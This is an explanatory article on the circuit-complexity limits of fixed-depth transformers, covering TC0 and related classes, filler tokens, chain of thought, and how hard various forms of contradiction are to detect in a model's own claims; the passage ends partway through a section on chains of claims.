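# Complexity limits on whether fixed-depth transformers can detect contradictions in their own outputs

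## What does it mean for a language model to detect a contradiction in its own outputs?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and it sometimes asserts things that cannot all be true. Detecting such a contradiction is a computational task whose input is a list of claims and whose output is "consistent" or "contradictory". Computational complexity theory, which studies how much work a task needs as its input grows, has exact results about tasks of this form. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which do a fixed number of consecutive steps for each piece of text they write, but some checks for contradiction seem to need more steps as the number of claims grows.

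### How a transformer reads and writes

A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) by adding a vector that represents the token to one that represents its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which takes in and puts out one vector per position. "Fixed depth" means that the designers set the number of layers and it stays the same for every input. A model with 80 layers uses all 80 whether it is given a ten-word question or a two-hundred-page contract.

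Inside a layer, attention moves information between positions. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of what the architecture can compute, gives the full definition. Position i computes a query q_i from its vector, and every position j computes a key k_j and a value v_j from its own. The score of j for i is the dot product q_i · k_j, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and position i receives the weighted average of the values. In models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, a restriction called future masking. A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately.

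All positions go through these operations at once. A longer text gives each layer more positions and more pairs to score, so the computation gets wider, but the number of layers stays the same.

A pass is one run of the input through all the layers. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to pick the next token. For a yes-or-no question, it can instead turn that vector into a number between 0 and 1, where one half or more counts as yes. To write a whole sentence, the model appends each new token to the input and runs another pass.

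In chain of thought, the model uses the same loop to write intermediate tokens and read them back before answering. Each token takes one pass, and each pass can use the tokens from earlier passes, so the number of consecutive steps grows with the number of intermediate tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta treat the number of intermediate tokens as a limited resource, like time or memory, and express it as a function f(n) of the input length n.

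The context window is the text a model can take in during one pass. Every real model has a maximum window, but the theory lets inputs grow without limit. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) defends this assumption on the grounds that a maximum length makes every problem finite and so erases most of the differences between easy and hard ones. It adds that real windows keep growing and that some theoretical limits seem to matter at modest lengths. Its example is telling whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones, which some idealised versions of the transformer provably cannot do and trained transformers failed to learn in experiments on strings of 2 to 50 bits.

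### Contradiction, falsehood and the size of a clash

A claim set is any collection of statements whose joint truth is in question, such as everything a model asserts in one answer. It is consistent if all its claims could be true at once, and contradictory otherwise. A consistent set can still contain only false claims, as when a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, that the federal parliament is there, and that Canberra has no role in government. A contradictory set always contains at least one false claim, but the contradiction alone is not enough to identify which.

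He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, warn that "consistency should not be equated with truth", because a system that deletes claims until the rest agree may delete the claim from the one source that was right.

Models with the same accuracy can also differ in how often they contradict themselves. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, each in two equivalent wordings, and gets 180 of the 200 answers right, for an accuracy of 90%. If the 20 errors fall on both wordings of the same ten questions, the model never contradicts itself. If they fall on twenty different questions, it contradicts itself on a fifth of the questions. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tests current models on reworded questions of this kind and concludes that high accuracy does not guarantee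 consistent answers across logically equivalent wordings.

Whether sentences in ordinary language contradict each other can depend on unstated assumptions. "The desk is brown" and "the desk is pink" conflict only if we assume that a desk has one colour. Such assumptions have to be added to the claim set, or to agreed rules for reading it, before the question of consistency has a definite answer. Logical formulas don't need these additions because they state everything relevant explicitly. For a formula, "consistent" means the same as "satisfiable", which is to say that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes the whole formula true. The theorems of complexity theory are about problems in this explicit form, so they apply to natural language only as far as the claims can be translated into it.

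Suppose a model writes that Ana is older than Ben, Ben is older than Cy, and Cy is older than Ana. Any two of these claims can be true together. For example, the first two are true if Ana is 40, Ben is 30 and Cy is 20. But all three can't be true, because the first two imply that Ana is older than Cy. A checker that compared the claims only two at a time would miss the contradiction.

These three claims form a minimal contradictory set: they cannot all be true, but if any one is removed, the rest can be. He and colleagues use the logicians' term, minimal unsatisfiable subset. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (Song, Son and Lee, 2025) gives an example that doesn't involve ordering: a train arrives either at 8 or at 9; it does not arrive at 8; it does not arrive at 9. Here too, any two of the statements can be true together. Every finite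 contradictory claim set contains at least one minimal contradictory set, and a large one may contain many, some of which overlap.

A minimal contradictory set, meaning one that becomes consistent if any claim is removed, can be any size. If a thousand people stand in a ring and each is said to be older than the next, the thousand claims contradict one another, but any 999 of them are compatible. He et al. prove that checking claims in pairs fails for a whole family of cases, which can be illustrated with hotel guests. Suppose four guests have three rooms between them, and for each pair of guests there is a claim that the two do not share a room. Any two of these six claims are compatible, and so are any five, but all six together would require a fourth room.

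Their other construction makes contradictions harder to detect. People sit around a table, and each claim states whether a person voted the same way as the neighbour on their left or the opposite way. Going once round the table has to lead back to the starting vote, so the claims are consistent exactly when the number of "opposite" claims is even. Changing any single claim changes whether the whole set is consistent, and a sample that leaves out even one claim gives no information about whether it is.

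Checking groups of more than two claims by brute force soon becomes infeasible. A computer can check the 435 pairs among thirty claims, or the 4,950 among a hundred, but thirty claims have more than a billion subsets.

Detecting a contradiction could mean noticing that one exists or identifying the claims responsible, and models are much better at noticing. He et al. gave models sets of 24 to 32 claims with two to six planted contradictions and asked for the largest consistent subset. Of the claims Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept, 99.7% belonged in that subset. But it also discarded 38% of the claims it should have kept, even though each planted contradiction was a direct conflict between two claims. He et al. suggest that a model may recognise that some claims must be removed without locating the conflict.

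The circuit theorems are about noticing, which means answering yes or no to whether a set of claims is contradictory. A model solves this problem only if it answers correctly for every claim set of every length. A model that is right on nearly all the claim sets people care about can fail that standard and still be useful. False alarms count as errors, as do missed contradictions. A program that always answered "contradictory" would never miss a contradiction, but it would not be detecting them, because it would give the same answer for consistent claims.

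### Where the clashing claims are

What a model would have to do to detect a contradiction depends on whether the claims are already in its context window, are still being written, or were made in separate conversations.

In the simplest case, the model is asked to check a finished answer that is still in its context window. Who wrote the answer makes no difference to the computation. Strobl and colleagues write that each token the model produces "becomes part of the input at the next time step", and the next pass computes a function of that token sequence. Chat systems mark which turns belong to the model, but those marks are also tokens in the sequence.

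Practical systems store the keys and values of earlier positions to save work, but these contain no information beyond the text itself. Because of future masking, the stored numbers at a position depend only on the tokens up to that position. A fresh copy of the same model, reading the text for the first time, would compute the same numbers, apart from rounding. So a theorem about what one pass can compute on arbitrary input holds unchanged for input that the model wrote itself.

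A model might rarely produce, unprompted, the sets of claims that a shallow computation cannot check for contradictions. But a user can put any list of claims into a model's output by asking the model to repeat it, so these hard cases can still occur.

While the model is still writing, it has no finished set of claims to check, and it must choose each token so that a consistent continuation remains possible. Similarly, if some relatives can't sit together at a dinner, filling the first table a certain way may make the rest of the seating plan impossible, even though no one is in the wrong seat yet. Choosing tokens this way can be harder than checking a finished text. Strobl and colleagues cite a proof that, unless P equals NP (two classes defined below), there are kinds of text that are quick to check once complete but that no model writing token by token can reliably generate in a reasonable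 time.

Claims from separate conversations raise a different difficulty. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Macaw, a question-answering model, answered yes to "Is a magpie a bird?", yes to "Does a bird have wings?" and no to "Does a magpie have wings?" If the second answer covers all birds, the three answers are a minimal contradictory set, like the three claims about Ana, Ben and Cy. Sometimes two answers are enough, as when Llama 2 70B affirmed both that an albatross is an organism and that it is not.

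When a model gives such answers in separate conversations, no forward pass has all of them in its input, and extra computing power within a pass cannot make up for the missing text. The model stays consistent only if training gave it compatible answers to the individual questions, or if it works out each time how it would answer the related ones. Pasting the transcripts into one context window removes this obstacle, and the task becomes finding contradictions in a given text.

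### The classes of problems

Complexity theory sorts problems like this reading task into classes by the resources they need as the input length n grows. The smaller classes are defined using circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which performs a simple operation such as AND, OR or NOT, with wires that never loop back. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit handles only one input length, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits. Theorists usually also require that a simple procedure can generate the whole family. Without this condition, called uniformity, the circuits could have answers built into them that no computer could work out.

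One forward pass of a transformer resembles a constant-depth circuit because, in both, the number of layers stays fixed while the width grows with the input. This similarity underlies the theorem that one pass, under realistic assumptions about numerical precision, can solve only problems in the class TC0.

The larger classes are defined by ordinary step-by-step machines with limited memory or time. Logarithmic memory is enough to remember a few places in the input but far too little to copy it. "Polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Each class in the table contains all the classes above it.

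| Class | What solves its problems | An everyday problem in the class |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, whose AND and OR gates take any number of inputs | Is a given name anywhere on the guest list? |
| TC0 | The same circuits with majority gates added, which output 1 when at least half their inputs are 1 and so allow counting | Did more than half of the voters say yes? |
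| NC1 | Circuits of logarithmic depth whose gates take at most two inputs each | After a long series of shuffles, are five cups all back where they started? |
| L | A machine with logarithmic memory | On a map of two-way roads, can one drive from one town to another? |
| NL | A machine with logarithmic memory that may guess | Can one still get there if the roads are one-way? |
| P | A machine that runs in polynomial time | Given a pantry and a book of recipes, some of which make ingredients for others, can one cook a certain dish? |
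| NP | A machine that can check a proposed solution in polynomial time | Does a social network contain a group of a given size who are all friends with one another? |

A machine that "may guess" answers yes if some series of guesses would lead it to yes. On the one-way map, it guesses the next turning at each junction and needs to remember only where it is now. The last problem in the table is to find 300 Facebook users who are all mutual friends. It comes from *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two theorists. Given 300 names, a computer can quickly check all 44,850 friendships, but nobody knows a way to find the names that is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

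A reduction translates every case of one problem into a case of another with the same answer. For example, the claims about ages can be translated into a street map with a junction for each person and a one-way street from X to Y for each claim that "X is older than Y". The claims contradict each other exactly when some route leads from a junction back to itself, as it does from Ana to Ben to Cy to Ana. Any method for finding such routes can therefore detect contradictions among such claims. The translation has to be easy compared with the problems themselves, since otherwise it could solve the first problem on its own.

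A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. Complete problems are therefore the hardest in their class, and an efficient solution to one gives an efficient solution to all the rest. Strobl and colleagues explain that tracking the five cups is complete for NC1, even though a child can do it by following one shuffle at a time. If a family of constant-depth circuits with majority gates could determine where the cups end up, every problem in NC1 would be in TC0 and the two classes would be equal. Finding a route on two-way roads is complete for L, and the one-way version is complete for NL. The recipe problem is complete for P, and the friendship problem is complete for NP.

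Each class in the table contains the one before it, but between adjacent rows, theorists have proved only the first step to be a strict increase, because AC0 circuits cannot compute a majority vote. Kolaitis and Sengupta (August 2026) list even whether TC0 equals P as an open question, and Computational Complexity in December 2026 still ranked P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics. So if a check for contradictions is complete for NL, for example, the claim that no single pass can carry it out at every length depends on TC0 and NL being different, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved.

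## What can a fixed-depth transformer compute in one pass?

One pass of a fixed-depth transformer can solve only problems in TC0, the class of problems solvable by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with majority gates. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) prove this in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* for every choice of weights, so training cannot get around it. They assume that the number of layers is fixed and that every vector inside the model takes up at most c log n bits, where n is the length of the input and c is a constant. Several kinds of consistency check seem to lie outside TC0, which would rule them out. A transformer may also be unable to solve some problems inside TC0, because the theorem gives only an upper limit.

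### From layers to circuits

The limit on bits restricts how much of the text one position can hold. Pointing to one position in a window of 256,000 tokens takes 18 bits. A vector with a few times that many bits can point to several positions but can't store the whole text, so the model has to spread its work over many positions.

Short vectors also keep lookup tables small, and most of the proof consists of lookup tables. A function of two 10-bit numbers, for example, has about a million possible inputs. A circuit can give each input its own AND gate, which outputs 1 on that input alone. For each bit of the answer, an OR gate combines the outputs of the AND gates for all inputs where that bit should be 1. With NOT gates at the start, the table is three levels deep, however complicated the function is. For inputs of c log n bits, the table has 2^(c log n) = n^c rows, so its size is polynomial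 in n.

Merrill and Sabharwal turn each layer of the transformer into a piece of circuit in five steps:

1. For each pair of positions i and j, a table computes the inner product q_i · k_j and its exponential. The circuit contains a separate copy of the table for each of the n² pairs, and all the copies work at once. This takes three levels.
2. Softmax divides each exponential by the sum of all of them. Together, n numbers are far too long for a lookup table, so the circuit adds them with majority gates. This takes some number of levels, a, which is the same for every n.
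3. More tables divide each exponential by the sum and multiply the result by the value v_j, in three levels.
4. The circuit adds up the n weighted values for each position, which takes another a levels.
5. The feed-forward network transforms each position separately, so a table can replace it, in three levels.

One layer therefore takes 9 + 2a levels. A model with d layers takes 3 + (9 + 2a)d levels, three of which turn the tokens into vectors. If a were 10, an 80-layer model would become a circuit with 2,323 levels. A longer text would make that circuit wider without adding levels.

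Only the two additions need majority gates. Adding n bits means counting the ones. A majority gate with added constant inputs can test whether at least k bits are 1, so a row of these gates, one for each k from 1 to n, finds the count all at once. To add longer numbers, the circuit counts the ones in every binary column at the same time, then combines the column totals in a constant number of further levels.

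### How the limit depends on attention and precision

The additions come from attention averaging over many positions. Without averaging, a transformer is much weaker. *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (Hao, Angluin and Frank, 2022) covers unique hard attention, in which each position copies from the single position with the highest score, or the leftmost one in a tie. A circuit can find that position by comparing all pairs of scores and using an AND gate to pick the one that no other score beats. This requires no counting, so these transformers can solve only problems in AC0.

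These transformers are still good at searching. Hao and colleagues describe one with two layers that checks whether a string reads the same backwards. The first layer compares each symbol with its mirror image, and the second looks for a mismatch. But no transformer of this kind can determine, at every length, whether most votes were yes or whether the number of ones in a string is even. Such transformers therefore can't check the previous section's claims about voters around a table, which are consistent exactly when the number of "opposite" claims is even. These limits don't depend on any unproved conjecture, because both problems are provably outside AC0.

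Averaging hard attention removes the restriction with a small change: positions that tie for the highest score share the weight equally. A position can then average all the votes and compare the result with one half. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith, 2021) proves that transformers of this kind go beyond AC0 but stay within TC0 when they store values as floating-point numbers. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* extends the TC0 limit to softmax attention, which real models use.

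More precise numbers would not lift the limit. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, allows the number of bits to grow as any fixed power of n. Lookup tables no longer work, since a table for n-bit numbers has 2^n rows, so Chiang gives a circuit for each operation instead:

- For exponentials, the circuit adds up enough terms of the series 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + …, and it can compute all the terms in parallel.
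- For sums, it groups numbers of similar size and adds each group exactly. The groups are so far apart in size that only the largest two can affect the rounded total.
- For division, it uses a known constant-depth circuit that multiplies many numbers together.

Even with exact real numbers, a softmax transformer could solve a problem outside TC0 only if, for every fixed k, some of its outputs came within 2^(−n^k) of the boundary between yes and no, where n is the input length. No physical computer could measure a difference that small on a long text.

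Real models store each number in a fixed number of bits, often 16, however long the text is. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, prove that a transformer with constant precision can solve only problems in AC0. This result concerns texts that grow without limit, and Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, estimate how long a text has to be before it matters. A position that attends equally to n tokens gives each a weight of 1/n, which rounds to zero if n is too large. This happens beyond about 2,000 tokens in an 8-bit format. In the common 16-bit formats, the threshold is about 10^8 tokens for float16 and 10^42 for bfloat16, far more than any text a model reads, so TC0 is the more realistic description of 16-bit models.

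Rounding can still make different counts indistinguishable long before the weights vanish. Between 0.5 and 1, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 1/256, so it stores 500/1,000 and 501/1,000 as the same number. To distinguish them, a model would have to spread the count over several numbers or keep some of them at higher precision. Reducing the precision of the weights alone, a common way to make models cheaper to run, does less harm. London and Kanade find that a transformer can keep the power of TC0 if the vectors passing between its layers keep logarithmic precision and its feed-forward networks can still compare numbers exactly.

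The theorems also differ in uniformity, the requirement that a simple procedure can generate the circuits for all input lengths. Uniformity matters because ordinary programs define the classes L, NL and P, which contain TC0 only in its uniform version. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* shows that a program with logarithmic memory can write out the circuits. Chiang meets the stricter condition that a program can answer any question about a circuit's wiring in time proportional to log n.

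### What TC0 contains

TC0 includes most of ordinary arithmetic, despite its constant depth. Chiang lists comparing two numbers, finding the largest of n numbers, adding or multiplying n numbers, and dividing one number by another. Division is the surprising one, because the method taught in schools finds one digit at a time and uses each to get the next. William Hesse was the first to prove, in 2001, that uniform circuits of constant depth can do it.

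Sorting is also in TC0. A circuit compares every pair of items at once, then counts how many items come before each one. That count gives the item's place in the sorted list. Sorting a thousand names this way takes more gates than sorting ten, but the same depth.

The paper on logic shows that division is also as hard as anything a transformer can do in one pass. For any log-precision transformer, simple rules turn each input into two whole numbers, and one particular bit of their quotient is the model's yes-or-no answer. This holds even for a large model with 80 layers, if the numbers are long enough.

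A fixed-depth transformer can detect many contradictions with this kind of arithmetic. Suppose a model writes the minutes of a board meeting. It states that seven of the twelve members attended, but then lists only six attendees. It ends the minutes with a list of all twelve members.

A transformer can detect this contradiction with two layers. In the first, each of the twelve names in the final list attends to the same name in the attendance list and stores a 1 if there is a match and a 0 if there isn't. In the second, the last position gives equal weight to these twelve numbers and receives their average, 6/12 or 0.5. Other attention heads in the same layer can fetch the words "seven" and "twelve". The feed-forward network then compares 0.5 with 7/12, which is about 0.58, and the model outputs "contradictory".

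With 1,200 members instead of twelve, two layers would still be enough, although the numbers would need more bits to distinguish 700 from 699. In practice, it may be harder to recognise that "Dr Okafor" and "Ngozi" are the same person, which this construction assumes is already known.

Chiang, Cholak and Pillay (2023), in *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders*, identify a family of counting checks that transformers can do. They define a logical language for counting the positions in a text that have some property and comparing those counts using addition and fixed multiples. For every statement in this language, some transformer can determine whether that statement is true of a given text. One of their examples is the statement that a string has exactly twice as many ones as zeros. If a model lists votes and reports that two thirds of them were yes, the same check determines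 whether the report matches the list.

Their result is about encoders, which are transformers without future masking. Chat models use future masking, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note that this makes them strictly weaker than encoders in a single pass.

The problem of the voters around a table, which unique hard attention cannot solve, is also in TC0. The circuit has a row of gates, where gate k outputs 1 if at least k claims are "opposite". If there are five such claims, gates 1 to 5 output 1 and the rest output 0. The number of claims is odd exactly when the last gate to output 1 is odd-numbered, which a few AND and OR gates can check. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) describes recent constructions in which softmax transformers also solve this problem with a fixed number of layers, given suitable position vectors. So the architecture is not always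 the reason trained transformers fail to learn it.

### Filler tokens

A transformer probably can't solve every problem in TC0 without extra computation. An attention layer compares about n² pairs of positions, but some problems in TC0 may need circuits with n³ or n^10 gates. One way to add computation is to append filler tokens, which are meaningless symbols such as dots, to the input.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, prove that transformers with averaging hard attention can solve exactly the problems in uniform TC0 when given polynomially many filler tokens. Their construction assigns a separate piece of work to each filler token. For example, a model could search 100 claims for contradictions among up to three of them by using a million (100³) filler tokens. Each token would fetch one combination of three claims and test whether they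 can all be true together. A later layer would check whether any test failed.

This would catch the contradiction among the three claims about Ana, Ben and Cy but miss the one in the ring of a thousand people. In general, n^k filler tokens are enough to check every combination of k items, but k must be fixed in advance.

Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) find in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that, with a constant number of layers and polynomially many filler tokens, precision is the only design detail that affects this result. With constant precision, transformers can solve exactly the problems in AC0, because they can't keep an unlimited count. With precision that grows as log n, they can solve exactly those in TC0, and faster growth doesn't let them solve more. Wider vectors can't make up for constant precision, and the choice between softmax and averaging hard attention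 makes no difference. These findings assume that each token has enough bits in total to give every position its own label.

| Attention | Bits per number | Filler tokens | Problems one pass can solve | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | Any number | None | Only problems in AC0 | Hao and colleagues |
| Averaging hard | Floating-point, about log n | None | Only problems in TC0 | Merrill and colleagues |
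| Softmax | About log n | None | Only problems in TC0 | Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) |
| Softmax | Polynomial in n | None | Only problems in TC0 | Chiang |
| Softmax or averaging hard | Constant | Polynomially many | Exactly AC0 | Svete and colleagues |
| Softmax or averaging hard | About log n or more | Polynomially many | Exactly TC0 | Svete and colleagues |

The exact results in the last two rows allow different weights for each input length, as long as a program with logarithmic memory can generate them all. A real model uses the same weights for every length. The 2025 construction by Merrill and Sabharwal uses a single set of weights, but it only works for averaging hard attention. Svete and colleagues conjecture that without filler tokens, transformers of modest size can't solve everything in either class.

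Filler tokens add parallel computation but no depth. They are all in the input before the pass begins, and each layer processes them at the same time as the other tokens. A million filler tokens let an 80-layer model compute at a million more positions, but the model still runs only 80 layers in sequence. Chain of thought, by contrast, adds sequential steps.

Running the model a fixed number of times doesn't escape the limit either. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Ceiling of a Task* that any constant number of passes is still equivalent to a constant-depth circuit. If a user asks for a one-word verdict on a list of claims, then asks "Are you sure?" and gets another one-word verdict, the whole exchange is still a TC0 computation. The same is true if the model writes out its reasoning and someone replaces it with filler before the model answers.

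The researchers tested this replacement on a version of the five-cup problem in which the cups can end up in 60 orders. Small transformers that had learned to write down the order after each shuffle solved every length tested, from 8 to 128 shuffles. When they replaced these notes with text containing no information from them, accuracy fell to chance, 1 in 60. The theorem can't explain the whole drop for short inputs, because models trained without notes did well until the series of shuffles became too long for their number of layers. The models trained with notes had apparently never learned to solve the problem without them.

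Filler tokens can nonetheless help with problems that need more width. London and Kanade, who call them pause tokens, prove that they make transformers strictly more powerful at constant precision. Without pause tokens, a transformer can be simulated by a circuit whose size is some fixed power of n, and some problems in AC0 need larger circuits. With polynomially many pause tokens, a transformer can simulate any AC0 circuit, because each token can represent one gate or wire. The proof applies to non-uniform families. At logarithmic precision, pause tokens are enough to reach all of TC0, but nobody has proved that transformers need them, because theorists don't know how to show that a problem in TC0 requires large circuits.

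London and Kanade also trained two-layer transformers to tell whether a string of 20 to 300 bits has an odd number of ones. With future masking and no pause tokens, accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. Without masking, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to about 200 bits. Models with masking and one pause token per bit did better still. Masking lowers accuracy so much because only the last position can attend to the whole string. Pause tokens come after the string, so they can all attend to the whole string too.

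But when London and Kanade trained these models only on the final answer, none did better than guessing at any length. The successful models were also trained on the correct intermediate results: whether the string had at least one 1, at least two, and so on. The masked models without pause tokens received different hints, because most of their positions could not have computed these results, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pause tokens. The experiment does show that a shallow transformer can use the extra width if its training data specify what each token should compute.

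## How hard is it to tell whether a set of claims is consistent?

The difficulty depends on the form of the claims. A shallow circuit can check whether a text both asserts and denies the same fact, but no computer program can check every set of claims that uses "every" and "some". The table ranks ten forms, roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

| Form of the claims | A contradiction of this form | How hard the check is | Can one pass do it at every length? |
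|---|---|---|---|
| Plain facts and their denials | The shop is open. The shop is not open. | In AC0 | Yes |
| A nested claim about a fully described situation | Ana is in, Ben is out and Cy is in. Either Ben is in, or Ana is in and Cy is out. | NC1-complete | Only if TC0 = NC1 |
| Swaps of five cups and a claim about the final order | The red cup is first. The first and third cups change places. The red cup is still first. | NC1-complete | Only if TC0 = NC1 |
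| Equalities and one inequality | Ana and Ben arrived on the same day. So did Ben and Cy. Ana and Cy arrived on different days. | L-complete | Only if TC0 = L |
| "Older than" | Ana is older than Ben, Ben is older than Cy, and Cy is older than Ana. | NL-complete | Only if TC0 = NL |
| If-then claims that link two facts | If Ana comes, Ben comes. If Ben comes, Cy comes. Ana is coming. Cy is not. | NL-complete | Only if TC0 = NL |
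| Odd and even | An odd number of Ana, Ben and Cy voted yes. An even number of Ana and Ben did. Cy voted no. | ⊕L-complete | Only if TC0 = ⊕L |
| Rules with several premises and one conclusion | If the door is locked and the alarm is on, the guard leaves. The door is locked. The alarm is on. The guard stays. | P-complete | Only if TC0 = P |
| Any combination of "and", "or" and "not" | Exactly one of Ana, Ben and Cy has the key. Ana or Ben has it. Cy has it. | NP-complete | Only if TC0 = NP |
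| "Every" and "some" | Every member has a sponsor. Ana is a member. Nobody sponsors Ana. | Undecidable | No |

The table includes one new class, ⊕L (pronounced "parity-L"). It consists of the yes-or-no problems that can be solved by a machine that has logarithmic memory and can make guesses, where the answer is yes when an odd number of the possible sequences of guesses end in yes. ⊕L contains L and lies inside P, but nobody knows how it compares with NL.

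The last column follows from the TC0 limit on one pass and the definition of a complete problem. Merrill and Sabharwal draw this kind of conclusion for rules with several premises and for arbitrary combinations of "and", "or" and "not". They add that a transformer may still solve these problems easily when the input is short.

### Contradictions of limited size

A circuit can detect a fact and its denial by comparing every pair of claims in parallel and combining the results with an OR gate. A transformer needs only two layers for this if each claim already has its own vector. In the first layer, each claim attends to an earlier claim about the same fact with the opposite sign, and stores a 1 if such a claim exists. In the second, the last position checks whether any claim stored a 1.

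The same approach works for larger groups. Suppose that every minimal contradictory set has at most k claims, where k is a constant, and that each claim takes up at most c log n bits, which is enough to name a few people or facts. A circuit can then test all n^k groups of k claims in parallel. Each test is a lookup table with 2^(kc log n) = n^(kc) rows and three levels of gates. An OR gate on top combines the results. The circuit has four levels, polynomial size and no counting gates, so the check is in AC0.

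Polynomial size can still be large. A thousand claims form about 166 million groups of three, while an attention layer compares positions only two at a time. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) cites a related result by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky that a single attention layer can find two numbers in a list that add up to zero, modulo some large number, but not three. For larger groups, a model needs more layers or the filler tokens described in the previous section.

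The argument works only if each claim is short. Otherwise, a writer could join a thousand claims with "and" into one long claim that contradicts itself. That claim would be a minimal contradictory set of size one, but checking it would be as hard as checking the original thousand.

However, checking small groups of claims is enough if every large contradiction comes with a small one. Suppose a text gives everyone's age and also says who is older than whom. If the "older than" claims form a ring, at least one of them must conflict with the stated ages of the two people it compares, so checking groups of three claims is enough.

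### A contradiction through fifty people

Without the ages, the check is harder. In a smaller version of the first section's ring, fifty people are numbered from 1 to 50. Removing the claim that person 20 is older than person 21 lets the others all be true. From oldest to youngest, the order would be 21 to 50, then 1 to 20. Removing any other single claim also makes the rest consistent, so the fifty claims form a minimal contradictory set.

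A checker that tested all 1,225 pairs of these claims, or all 19,600 groups of three, would find no contradiction. If the fifty claims were scattered among a thousand, there would be about 10^85 groups of fifty to test. A longer text can contain a larger ring, so no constant group size k is enough for every text.

Part of a ring may not give even a statistical hint about the whole. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a puzzle in which links join 2n points into either one ring of 2n or two rings of n. The solver must say whether two marked points are in the same ring. Any n − 1 of the links have the same distribution in both cases, so for n = 50 a solver that looks at only 49 links can do no better than guess.

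A circuit can find large rings without testing every group by building up chains. In the first round, for each pair of people X and Y, it checks whether some Z is younger than X and older than Y. This finds all chains of two claims. The next round joins these into chains of up to four, and the round after that reaches eight. Six rounds reach 64, which is enough to show that a ring of fifty would make person 1 older than person 1. A ring of a million people takes 20 rounds. Each round needs only two levels of gates, but the number of rounds grows with the size of the ring. The theorem concerns what happens as rings keep growing, so it doesn't imply that an 80-layer model must miss a ring of fifty.

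Some large contradictions are easy to find. Suppose the fifty people sit around a table and the claims, listed in seating order, state whether each person is older or younger than the neighbour on their left. These claims contradict one another only if all fifty use "older" or all fifty use "younger". Two AND gates, an OR gate and some NOT gates can check that for any number of people. The "older than" problem is hard because its claims can link any two people and come in any order.

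### Nested claims and five cups

If a text fully describes a situation, checking a simple claim against it only takes a lookup. Nested claims are harder, such as "either Ana is in and Ben is out, or Cy is in and either Di or Ed is out". A circuit can evaluate such a claim from the inside out, with one level of gates for each level of nesting. If the nesting never goes beyond three levels, a constant-depth circuit is enough. But the number of levels can grow in proportion to the length of the claim. Any such claim can be rewritten as a formula whose depth grows only logarithmically with the claim's length, which puts the evaluation problem in NC1. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) note in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that evaluating these formulas is also NC1-complete.

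In the cup problem, a text gives the starting order of five cups, lists a series of swaps and then states where a cup ended up. The claims contradict each other exactly when the last statement is wrong. David Barrington proved in 1989 that this problem is as hard as evaluating nested claims. His reduction turns each formula into a series of swaps that leaves every cup in place if the formula is false and moves all five cups around a loop if it is true.

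For a single fact such as "Ana is in", the series is one shuffle, which moves the cups around the loop if she is in and does nothing if she is out. For "A and B", the series has four parts:

1. the shuffles for A;
2. the shuffles for B;
3. the shuffles for A in reverse;
4. the shuffles for B in reverse.

If A is false, parts 1 and 3 have no effect and parts 2 and 4 cancel out. If B is false, parts 2 and 4 have no effect and parts 1 and 3 cancel out. If both are true, and the loops for A and B visit the cups in suitably different orders, the four parts together move all five cups around a new loop. To negate a formula, one adds a final shuffle that undoes its loop. "Or" can be built from "and" and "not".

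Each "and" produces a series at most four times as long as the longer of the two it combines. A formula of depth d therefore needs at most 4^d shuffles. If d is c log n, this bound is n^(2c), which is polynomial in n.

The construction needs at least five cups, and with four the problem is in TC0. He and colleagues state the general theorem that any finite system of reversible moves can replace the cups if it is "nonsolvable", a term from algebra for systems where this kind of construction never breaks down. The smallest such system has 60 moves, half of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects.

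Merrill and colleagues find the same structure in more ordinary texts. In one of their examples, five people each have a coin, and all the coins are dimes except Carl's. Checking a claim about who has the coin that isn't a dime after a long series of trades is equivalent to the cup problem. Following a chess game from a record that gives only the start and end square of each move has the same structure. By contrast, tracking a single light switch through a story is in TC0, because only the number of flips matters.

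### Chains of claims

Claims that pairs of people arrived on the same day can be drawn as a map, with a two-way road joining each pair. The claim that Ana and Zoe arrived on different days contradicts the rest exactly when a route leads from Ana to Zoe. Any road map can also be turned into such claims, so checking the claims is as hard as checking whether a route exists. *The Complexity of Satisfiability Problems* (Allender, Bauland and colleagues, 2009) uses this reduction to show how one extra form of claim changes the difficulty. Checking plain facts and their denials for consistency is in AC0, but adding claims of the form "these two facts are either both true or both false" makes the problem complete for L.

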